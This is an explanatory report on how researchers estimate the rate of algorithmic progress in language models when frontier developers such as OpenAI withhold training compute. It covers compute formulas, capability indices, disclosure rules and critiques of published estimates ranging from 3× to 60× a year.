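# Estimating algorithmic progress without data on closed frontier models

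## What is algorithmic progress, and what data does measuring it take?

Algorithmic progress in AI is the fall over time in the computation, or "compute", needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability. Researchers count compute in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single addition or multiplication. If one developer trains a model in 2023 that scores 70% on some test, and another reaches 70% in 2024 with half the compute, training has become twice as efficient in a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same measure, counting one algorithm as twice as good as another if it gets the same benchmark result with half the compute.

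Researchers usually state the rate of algorithmic progress as a factor per year. At 3× a year, developers next year will need a third of this year's compute for the same result. Published estimates run from 3× to 60× a year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI. If a law covers only models above some threshold of training compute, and a dangerous ability now takes ten times that threshold, developers could reach the ability below the threshold in about two years at 3× a year, or about seven months at 60×.

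The term "algorithmic progress" is loose because the usual measure combines everything other than raw compute, including cleaner training text. For this reason, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, uses the term "software progress" in the institute's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and he suspects that better data accounts for most of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists data and algorithms separately, alongside compute, as the three inputs to progress at the frontier, meaning among the most capable models of the day.

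In an early measurement of algorithmic progress, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) compared later networks with AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. Hernandez and Brown retrained AlexNet and counted the operations that later networks used to reach the same accuracy. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute. The gain would have been 30× if they had stopped training AlexNet after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, when it was within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy. They could run most of these networks themselves because the code was public, but nobody outside OpenAI can retrain GPT-4.

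Researchers apply the same measure to single techniques. A technique's compute multiplier is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same result (some papers say "compute-equivalent gain"). Batch normalization, a way of keeping the signals inside a network in a stable range, had a multiplier of 14× for one image-recognition target that Hernandez and Brown cite. A technique's multiplier often depends on the amount of compute at which it is measured. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had a multiplier over the older LSTM of 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

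Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. Hernandez and Brown estimated that between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and algorithms became 25 times as efficient. Together, these estimates imply a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute, a figure they call speculative. The more common definition leaves out hardware prices, but *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) also includes growth in hardware efficiency, the number of operations a dollar buys.

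### Counting training compute

For language models there is a standard approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training text, counted again each time the model passes over them. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, for two operations. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust each weight, takes about twice as many, adding four more.

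Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights. Alibaba has published that it has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²), or about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Counting parameters takes more care for many newer models because they are mixtures of experts. Such a model has many parallel blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters used for any one token are called active parameters. Training compute depends on these rather than on the total, so Epoch AI's *Estimation* advises counting only the active experts. Another Alibaba model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has about 30 billion parameters in total and about 3 billion active, as its name indicates. Using 30 billion in the formula would overstate its training compute about tenfold.

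Where N and D are missing, Epoch AI can estimate compute from hardware instead, multiplying the chips' running time by their peak speed and by the share of that speed the developer used. This method also requires details from the developer, or guesses at them. 6ND covers only the main training run. It leaves out failed runs and experiments, and compute for post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason at length, has to be added separately. Post-training has become a large part of what makes the best models good, but Epoch AI finds too little public data on its compute to estimate a trend.

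### Three numbers per model

To estimate the rate of algorithmic progress from existing models, a researcher needs each model's capability score, release date and training compute.

Measuring capability over several years is hard because a single benchmark is useful for only a year or two. After that, the best models all score near the top and it can no longer separate them. The weak models of five years ago would all score zero on the tests that challenge today's models. A capability index addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted its index to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model gets a number for capability and each benchmark gets a number for difficulty, on the same scale. If the two are equal, the predicted score is 50%, and as capability rises above difficulty,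 the prediction approaches 100% along an S-shaped curve. Two models with no benchmarks in common can be compared through other models that took benchmarks from both sets. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this method with a different scale. Its main rival in this literature, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, is simpler and in late 2025 was an average over ten benchmarks.

A single score per model hides how its performance varies across tasks. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that tests geography from images. But fitting the index requires no information about how developers built the models, so a closed model, which its developer offers only as a service, gets a score as easily as an open one. The 2025 paper ranks GPT-5 highest, at 2.65, on the same scale as Meta's downloadable Llama models.

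Outsiders can get two of the three numbers for a closed model. The developer announces the release date, and anyone with access can run the benchmarks. The developer doesn't disclose training compute, and usually doesn't disclose N or D either. Other models have missing data too. For the 2024 study, Ho and colleagues collected over 400 language models, mostly from published papers, but could use only about 231 because the rest lacked a usable test result, a parameter count, a dataset size or a date. But the frontier models with missing compute are the ones people most want to know about.

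An error in a single compute figure can greatly change an estimate of algorithmic progress. Suppose two models released a year apart have the same index score, and the older took 10²⁵ FLOP to train while the newer took 2.5 × 10²⁴. The newer model needed a quarter of the compute, so progress ran at 4× a year. Now suppose the older model is closed, and 10²⁵ is an outsider's guess that could be wrong by a factor of three either way. The true figure could be anywhere from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the rate could be anywhere from 1.3× a year, which would mean algorithms barely improved, to 12× a year.

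The time between the models also matters, because a yearly rate is the ratio of the two compute figures raised to the power 1/t, where t is the gap in years. Any error in that ratio is raised to the same power.

| True compute of the older model | Released 6 months apart | 1 year apart | 2 years apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.8× a year | 1.3× a year | 1.2× a year |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 16× a year | 4× a year | 2× a year |
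| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 144× a year | 12× a year | 3.5× a year |

Estimates of annual progress can be absurd when they compare models released close together. On Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and took roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain in a month compounds to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, over a year. Nobody believes that rate, because the two companies simply used very different amounts of compute to get similar results, and the release dates had little to do with the difference. Such accidents matter less in a long series of models, but missing compute figures add error to some points in the series and remove others altogether.

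An accurate compute figure can also omit most of the compute that went into a model. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of another, usually stronger, "teacher". Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, Google's BERT, with 3% of BERT's training compute. The usual accounting counts only the student's own training run, so DistilBERT looks like a more than thirtyfold gain in compute efficiency, though it could not have existed without BERT. In the 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models from their main analysis but said they could not be sure they had found them all, because developers often don't disclose distillation. They think it possible that OpenAI distilled o3, a frontier model in its time, partly from GPT-4.5.

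### Catching up and moving the frontier

People use "algorithmic progress" to mean two different rates. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed falls for an ability that models have already reached. This rate helps predict how soon a small group could train a model as capable as today's best. Frontier progress is the rate at which better algorithms improve the best models, beyond what added compute alone would have done. It is the rate needed to estimate how far the best models would improve if the supply of chips stopped growing.

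Catch-up progress and frontier progress can happen at different rates, and distillation is the clearest reason. It lets a follower reach a known level of capability with little compute, but, as Epoch AI points out, it doesn't let a developer whose largest run is 10²⁵ FLOP exceed the capability that run already achieved. A burst of distillation would speed up catch-up but might not advance the frontier.

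Catch-up progress is observable, at least in principle. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), fixes a level of ability, picks out each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through those models over time. This method needs only three numbers for each model: its ability, compute and date.

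Measuring frontier progress requires a counterfactual. To know what better algorithms contributed to the best model of 2025, one has to know how good a model the algorithms of 2023 would have produced with the compute of 2025. Hernandez and Brown describe this as scaling up the old models with more parameters, the data to match and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". Hardly anyone runs this experiment, because a developer with a large new budget spends it on the newest methods. Compute and algorithms have therefore improved together, which Epoch AI lists among the main obstacles to separating their contributions. The compute required can also be enormous. Hernandez and Brown guess that DQN, DeepMind's early game-playing system, might have needed a thousand times the compute or more to reach the level of AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go. Similarly, their own 44×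 figure leaves out whatever AlexNet contributed by reaching its accuracy for the first time.

The usual substitute for the experiment is a scaling slope: how much a capability score rises for a given proportional increase in training compute, with the algorithms held fixed. Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper writes it as

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the slope and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k they looked at families of models that a developer had trained at several sizes with one recipe. The average came to 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to the score.

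That is enough for a rough estimate of the counterfactual. The original GPT-4 scores 1.60 on the index and GPT-5 scores 2.65. At a slope of 0.168, closing that gap by scale alone would take about 500 times GPT-4's training compute. This estimate is very sensitive to the slope. Slopes for individual families ranged from 0.12, which would require about 6,000 times the compute, to 0.20, which would require about 200 times. All of these slopes come from Meta's Llama models, the only families with enough public data for the main analysis, and GPT-4's recipe may have scaled differently.

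The factor of 500 combines the effects of more compute and better algorithms. Even if the slope were known exactly, separating the two would require the ratio of GPT-5's training compute to GPT-4's. If GPT-5 took three times as much compute, algorithms account for a factor of about 170; if it took ten times as much, they account for about 50. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model.

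## What do frontier developers withhold, and who gets to see it?

OpenAI used to publish these figures. Its paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), gave the model's 175 billion parameters, its 300 billion training tokens and its training compute, 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. Readers could check the compute figure, since 6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) is 3.15 × 10²³. The paper also named the chips (Nvidia V100s in a Microsoft cluster) and gave each source's share of the training text, including 60% from a filtered web crawl.

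OpenAI stopped disclosing key details about its frontier models in 2023. It left the model's size, hardware, training compute and dataset out of the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". The report includes a chart showing that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final prediction error from training runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The chart's horizontal axis gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can see how steadily OpenAI's models improved with scale but not how much compute any of them used.

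Google made the same change at about the same time. In its 2022 paper on the language model PaLM, it disclosed that the model had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. In its 2023 report on the successor, PaLM 2, it withheld the model's size.

### What developers published in 2025

Developers now usually release a major model with a system card, a document mostly about safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI's card for o3 describes the training data in one sentence, as coming from the public internet, partner organisations, and users and human trainers. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 has a longer list that includes paid contractors and synthetic data (text written by AI models). Neither company gives amounts.

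Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 gives more detail about method. The models are mixtures of experts, Google trained them on its TPUv5p chips in groups of 8,960, and it used distillation for the smaller ones. But Google doesn't disclose the parameter and token counts, the total number of chips, or how long it used them. None of the three companies says how much compute it used for reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewarded for success.

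*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored these three models and the flagships of ten other companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Two scorers judged each indicator separately, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and companies could then contest the result. Four groups of indicators bear directly on algorithmic progress: where the data came from, the data's properties (including its size), compute, and basic facts about the model such as its size and architecture.

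| Model | Data sources (of 12) | Data properties (of 5) | Compute (of 9) | Model information (of 4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic Claude 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| xAI Grok 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Meta Llama 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Alibaba Qwen 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| IBM Granite 3.3 | 12 | 5 | 9 | 4 |

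OpenAI filled in its own submission, so its zeros aren't an oversight by the scorers. Of the 13 companies, only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute of the final training run. Both work at a far smaller scale than frontier developers. IBM put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at $10 million, and Writer put its model at $7–8 million. Wan and colleagues point out that the developers of the models that probably took the most compute disclose the least.

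IBM's cost breakdown also shows that only $2 million of its $10 million went to the final pre-training run. The rest went to data processing, the search for good training settings, and post-training. If other developers' budgets are similar, even a published FLOP count would leave out most of the resources behind a model. The developer Writer reported a different split, with about $6 million for compute and $1.5 million for research and development.

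### Is disclosure getting worse?

The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but that drop overstates the change. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept nine unchanged, and made several of the rest stricter. They also scored a different set of companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI were scored for the first time, and all three fell below the average. Seven companies wrote their own submissions, down from 14 the year before.

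Still, some companies did disclose less than before. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that its flagship model had taken 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train, but in 2025 it gave no figure for the new one. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. The stricter test explains part of these drops, but Amazon's score fell by only two points on the same test.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* draws on Epoch AI's database of notable models, which Epoch selects for reasons such as record performance or historical importance. Of the 95 notable models from 2025 whose release type the database records, 45 were available only through an API, which lets customers send queries to a model on the developer's servers. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code and made that code open source for four.

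Missing data can also create a false trend. In the AI Index, reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but the leading developers stopped reporting theirs during that period, so Stanford HAI thinks the flat line probably understates the real growth. Training compute shows no such plateau, because Epoch AI estimates it for many models whose developers don't report it.

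Those estimates vary a lot in quality. Epoch AI labels a compute figure "Confident" if it should be right to within a factor of 3, "Likely" for a factor of 10 and "Speculative" for a factor of 30. The earlier example of two models a year apart, with apparent progress of 4× a year, assumed a "Confident" figure. With a "Likely" figure, the rate could be from 0.4× a year, which would mean algorithms got worse, to 40×. With a "Speculative" figure, it could be from 0.13× to 120×.

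Other models have no compute estimate, so counts that depend on compute exclude them. Epoch AI notes that its counts of models above a compute threshold include only notable, publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate.

Some existing estimates of closed models' training compute also can't be used to measure algorithmic progress. Stanford HAI explains that Epoch AI can infer a model's compute from its benchmark scores when it has neither hardware details nor a parameter and token count, by comparing the model with others whose compute is known. This is reasonable for tracking how large training runs have become, but it assumes that the closed model turned compute into ability about as efficiently as the others did, which is what a study of algorithmic progress is trying to measure.

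OpenAI has become more open about the total size of its computing fleet. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, the company reported fleet power of about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. But OpenAI uses the same fleet to serve its products, run experiments and train models, so the total gives only a loose upper bound on the compute used to train any one model.

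### What open-weight developers leave out

Anyone can count the parameters of a model with downloadable weights, and several developers of such models, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta, also publish the number of training tokens. The index's compute scores therefore understate how well outsiders can estimate these models' training compute. DeepSeek, for example, got no credit for disclosing final-run compute, but it has reported that DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND formula. DeepSeek also reported, in a 2025 paper in *Nature*, that turning V3 into R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, compared with 2.8 million for V3 itself. No leading closed developer has published a comparable breakdown.

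These companies mostly withhold their data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Some models are fully open, including one that Mozilla mentions from a Swiss public consortium, which released the weights, data and training code. But the most capable open-weight models come from companies that don't release all of these.

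This makes it hard to test Anson Ho's suspicion that most of the gains come from better data. A researcher can calculate that a new open-weight model needed a third as much compute as an older one, but has no way to find out whether the developer improved the training method or just filtered the text better.

It is harder to tell whether a model was distilled from another. One indicator in the transparency index covers whether the developer names the models that its own model derives from, including any teacher. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all get credit for it. Meta said that it had trained Llama 4 Maverick, which has 17 billion active parameters, partly on the outputs of Behemoth, a then-unreleased model with 288 billion. But scorers can only assess what a company declares, so the index won't show whether a developer has quietly trained on the outputs of a rival's model.

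### The case for secrecy

OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons for withholding details of GPT-4. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge at the time that competition was the more pressing reason, though he expected safety to matter more later. Wan and colleagues also suggest that copyright lawsuits give developers a reason not to describe their training data, and that companies that have spent heavily on compute may regard it as their main advantage over rivals. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, adds that a model's size largely determines what it costs to run, so customers who knew the size could estimate the developer's markup.

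Developers have a competitive reason to withhold a model's training compute. Although a FLOP count doesn't tell a rival how to build anything, the rival could combine it with the model's public benchmark scores to calculate how efficiently the developer trains. A company that had found a way to halve its compute might well prefer that nobody knew this was possible.

Safety is a weaker reason for withholding this number. Knowing that a model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train doesn't help anyone misuse it. The safety argument is stronger for details of method, which could help less careful groups build dangerous models, but a developer could withhold those and still publish the total. Wan and colleagues also observe that Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason for not answering some of the index's questions, yet describe how they protect their model weights from theft, which is arguably a more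 sensitive subject.

Wan and colleagues argue that the wide spread of scores shows that companies choose secrecy and are not forced into it by the market. IBM met all 34 indicators on inputs, while Midjourney and Mistral met none. IBM is not a very convincing example, because it has little to lose by revealing the cost of a small model. DeepSeek is a better one, because it competes with the leading American developers and still publishes its parameter count, token count and chip-hours. However, a company trying to win users with free weights has less reason to hide these figures than one that sells access.

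Nikolić writes that when a closed model beats an open one, secrecy prevents outsiders from telling whether the cause was a better algorithm, better data or simply a much larger model.

### Who can see the figures in private

Regulators in the European Union can ask for nearly all the missing numbers. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that covers each model's architecture and parameter count, the amount and origin of its training data, and its training time and compute. Providers must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The duty began in August 2025, with a grace period until August 2027 for models already on the market.

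A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, includes a standard form for this documentation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, though the Act's own requirements still apply to both. The form specifies who may see each item. Training compute goes to the authorities, who must keep it confidential, but not to the businesses that build products on the model. The code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of this documentation, but this seems to have had little effect so far on what they disclose about inputs. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they said more about topics such as usage policies.

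The public gets a summary of the training data. In the Commission's template for it, developers report the amount of text in one of three bands, the highest of which is "more than 10 trillion tokens". Models trained on 15 trillion and 100 trillion tokens would both fall in that band, so the D in 6ND could be wrong by a factor of almost seven. The template also covers synthetic data and the models that produced it, which could reveal some distillation.

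The Act also requires a provider to notify the Commission when a model's training compute reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission must publish a list of models that it classes as posing systemic risk. A model's place on that list would suggest that it had passed the threshold but wouldn't prove it, because the Commission can also add models trained with less compute if it considers them capable enough.

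American state laws require less disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish safety information, but not the compute figure. Since January 2026, another California law, AB 2013, has required developers to post summaries of their training datasets, which can give the number of data points in general ranges. AlgeriaTech News' *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google posted theirs by the deadline, in varying depth, and that xAI challenged the law in federal court, arguing in part that it would expose trade secrets.

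Outside evaluators may soon see more than regulators do. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having third-party evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Later that month both companies and four others signed a voluntary White House accord that includes an external auditor, the Associated Press reported. An auditor could check that a company follows its own safety procedures without seeing its compute figures. Embedded evaluators would have more reason to ask for those figures, especially if they had to judge how quickly the company's models were improving, but they would probably have to keep them confidential.

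## What rates do studies of public models find?

Researchers who can't see developers' private figures estimate algorithmic progress from published compute and outside estimates of unpublished compute. Three studies from 2024 and 2025 estimate the rate at about 3×, about 6×, and between 16× and 60× a year. *The Closing Window* quotes the same overall range, 3× to 60×.

### Text prediction from 2012 to 2023

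The 3× figure comes from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who measured ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely options, so lower is better. They gathered results on the standard collections WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, which is mostly newspaper text. Researchers have reported perplexity on these for years, so the results cover a much longer period than those from most benchmarks.

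Ho and colleagues started from a scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022 with its Chinchilla model. In the simplified form that they used for most of their fits, it is

L = A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the model's average prediction error (perplexity is e^L), N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and A, B, α and β are constants. The error has one part that shrinks as the model gets bigger and another that shrinks as the data grow. Ho and colleagues then let both parts shrink with time as well:

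L = (A / N^α) × e^(−pt) + (B / D^β) × e^(−qt)

Here t is the number of years since a base year. If q is positive, a developer who uses the same amount of text each year gets a lower error each year. One year has the same effect as multiplying D by e^(q/β), which is the annual growth factor for "effective data". Effective parameters likewise grow by a factor of e^(p/α) each year. Since compute is about 6ND, multiplying the two growth factors gives the annual growth factor for effective compute.

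In Ho and colleagues' preferred fit, q is 0.038 and β is 0.030, so effective data grew by about 3.5× a year, while growth in effective parameters was close to zero. Taken literally, these estimates imply that almost all the progress came from getting more out of each token. But p and q are hard to estimate separately from the data, and only their combined effect is statistically significant. They also can't tell whether the gain per token came from better algorithms or better text.

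"Algorithmic progress in language models" tried about 90 versions of its formula and tested each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its result. In the preferred version, the compute needed for a given perplexity halved every 6.1 months, or fell by 3.9× a year. Pooling the different versions gave a halving time of 7.5 months, or 3× a year, which the abstract rounds to "approximately every 8 months".

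The 3× figure is much more uncertain than people who quote it often suggest. In the preprint, Ho and colleagues gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, or 1.8× to 5.3× a year, and Epoch AI's summary gives the same range. The published version gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or 1.5× to 64× a year. Between the two versions, Ho and colleagues corrected errors in the data and changed how they pooled the different formulas. The two abstracts also seem to report different kinds of interval, since 5 to 14 months matches the preprint's interval for the preferred formula alone, while 2 to 22 months covers the pooled results. The published range includes MIRI's 60×, though Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fastest rates in it.

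The result also depends on how training data is counted. Ho and colleagues counted each text once, however many times a model trained on it. When they counted every pass, the halving time fell from 6.1 months to 3.0, or from 3.9× a year to 16×. They had to exclude about 100 models whose number of passes was unknown, and they distrust the result because repeated passes over the same text help less and less.

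Of the roughly 231 usable models, 103 were transformers and most of the others were older recurrent networks such as LSTMs. Ho and colleagues used at most three models from any one paper, which removed about 50 more from the main fit. They also left out distilled models. Most of the models were small. About 80% of those with known training compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, compared with 3.14 × 10²³ for GPT-3.

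The sample includes closed models. Ho and colleagues name three models whose weights were never released, OpenAI's GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. The fit could include them because OpenAI and DeepMind published their parameter and token counts. The formula needs N and D separately, so the fit can't include a model such as GPT-4, for which OpenAI disclosed neither. The 3× rate therefore describes a period when developers usually published these figures even for closed models.

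Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000×. Over the same years, the compute in large training runs grew about a million-fold, so Ho and colleagues attribute more of the improvement to compute than to algorithms. They caution that they never directly observed a gain of even 10,000× between two models in their data. In their direct comparisons, the compute later models needed to match the perplexity of Megatron-LM, a 2019 model from Nvidia, halved every 11.7 months, a rate of only 2.0× a year. For another reference model, it halved every 16.6 months, or 1.7× a year.

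### Benchmark scores and a slope from Llama

In the 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues replaced perplexity with their capability index and restricted the main analysis to data from 2023 onwards. They estimated algorithmic progress in two steps, using the formula capability = k × ln(training compute) + b.

The first step is to find the scaling slope, k. Its average value of 0.168 comes from only twelve models, four each from Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families.

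The second step is to calculate b for every other model with a compute figure, by subtracting 0.168 × ln(training compute) from its capability score. A model with a high b is more capable than its compute alone would predict. Among non-distilled models that were the most capable at their release, b rose by 0.297 a year. To convert this into compute, suppose that an older model with compute F₁ and a newer one with compute F₂ are equally capable:

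k ln F₁ + b₁ = k ln F₂ + b₂

Rearranging gives F₁ / F₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁) / k). After one year the ratio is exp(0.297 / 0.168), so the compute needed falls by a factor of about 6 each year.

The frontier of the index rose by about 0.55 a year in total. Algorithms therefore get credit for a little over half of the rise, and the remaining 0.25 corresponds to compute growing about 4.5× a year. The value of k determines this split. If k is lower, added compute explains less of the improvement and more is left over for algorithms. Each point of improvement also becomes harder to get by adding compute, so it translates into a larger compute saving. Both effects push the estimated rate up, which is why the choice of Llama family matters so much:

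| Family used for the slope | k | Yearly rise in b | Rate among the most capable models (95% interval) | Rate among the models with the highest b (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2–10×) | 8× (6–10×) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1–10×) | 4× (3–6×) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7–50×) | 30× (20–40×) |

Across the three families, the possible rates range from 1× to 50× a year. The last column tracks the models with the highest b at each date, whether or not they were the most capable. Ho and colleagues call this the frontier of algorithmic quality. The average slope gives a rate of 9× a year, with a range of 3× to 40×. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 results than the others but found no good reason to exclude them.

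The most capable models in the second step are mostly closed. Ho and colleagues don't report how many of their 179 models are closed, but the 17 notable models whose scores they list were all paid services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They apply a slope from twelve of Meta's Llama models to systems whose recipes nobody outside those companies knows. The two groups differ in at least one obvious way, since every model that set a new record on the index after October 2024 was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and none of the twelve Llama models was.

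Many of the compute figures for closed models are also outsiders' estimates. With k at 0.168, a threefold error in an estimate shifts a model's b by 0.18, or more than seven months of algorithmic progress, and a tenfold error shifts it by 0.39, or almost 16 months. Errors partly cancel out across many models, but few models have ever been at the frontier.

Ho and colleagues tried several other approaches to the same question:

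| Approach | Rate a year |
| --- | --- |
| Include distilled models, and add Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family when estimating the slope | 5× |
| Estimate the slope from all models with compute figures, then follow the most capable | 2.7× (1.1–6.5×) |
| The same slope, following the models with the highest b | 3.5× (2.6–4.8×) |
| Fit compute and release date together in one regression | 20× (7–40×) |
| Find later models that matched earlier ones with less compute | 10× (median; 2–400×) |

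Using all models to estimate the slope is known to make the estimated rate of algorithmic progress too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the slope for compute includes some of the gains from better algorithms. This correlation also makes the two effects hard to separate in the single regression.

The last approach in the table measures catch-up directly. Ho and colleagues grouped models into narrow bands of capability and tracked the least compute anyone had used to reach each band. They considered this unreliable because they had so little data. The 300× and 400× results, for example, come from two bands that largely overlap, so they aren't really independent.

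### The least compute at each score

In December 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team used the direct approach as its main method. It took capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and training compute from Epoch AI's database, keeping only compute estimates that Epoch AI labels "Confident" or "Likely". For each score in a series (5, 10, 15 and so on), it fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model.

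| Score | Models that reached it | Models on the line | Fall in compute a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 80 | 7 | 16× |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | 70× |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | 11× |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | 9× |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | 17× |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | 26× |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | 17× |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | 2× |
| 55 | 6 | 2 | 11× |
| 60 | 3 | 2 | 6× |

The median of these rates is 16×. The 60× in the title of the analysis is a weighted average of the slopes (57× before rounding). MIRI chose the weights by judgement and gave no weight to scores of 50 and above, where each line has only two models.

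The weighted average depends heavily on the line for a score of 45, which covers less than seven months and implies that the compute needed to reach that score fell 30,000-fold a year. The line begins with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also passed 45 and used roughly a tenth as much compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates. That tenfold drop does not reflect a week of algorithmic progress. The median is the better summary of MIRI's data because it stays at 16× without the line for 45, while the weighted average falls from 57× to about 25×.

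With only Grok 3 removed, the line for 45 still falls by more than 3,000× a year. When MIRI removed both Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, another model that took a great deal of compute, the weighted average fell only to 44×. With only compute estimates rated "Confident", the weighted average was 47× and the median 13×.

MIRI doesn't give a count of closed models either, but closed models are the first points on several of its lines. GPT-4 is first on the lines for 5, 10, 15 and 20, and Grok 3 is first on the line for 45. Epoch AI rates its compute estimates for both as "Likely", which means they could be off by a factor of 10. GPT-4 also scores 21.5, far above 5 or 10. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an earlier and weaker model that scores 8.3, would have been a better start for the lowest line, but it has no compute estimate. Later points include very small open-weight models, such as the 1.2-billion-parameter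 version of LG's EXAONE 4.0.

Because the method always picks the model with the least compute, a single compute figure that is much too low can determine a line. Early versions of the analysis gave rates of around 200× a year, until MIRI found that Epoch AI's database had the wrong compute for two models.

As a check, MIRI compared two Alibaba models whose parameter and token counts are public. It estimated that training took 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Qwen2.5-72B, including a 10% allowance for post-training, and 7.8 × 10²³ for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months later and did better on benchmarks with an eleventh of the compute. That is a rate of about 46× a year, before counting the improvement in ability. This is stronger evidence than most of the lines because it doesn't depend on guesses about a closed model. But it is only one pair of models from one company,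 and MIRI picked them partly because both were close to the most efficient of their time.

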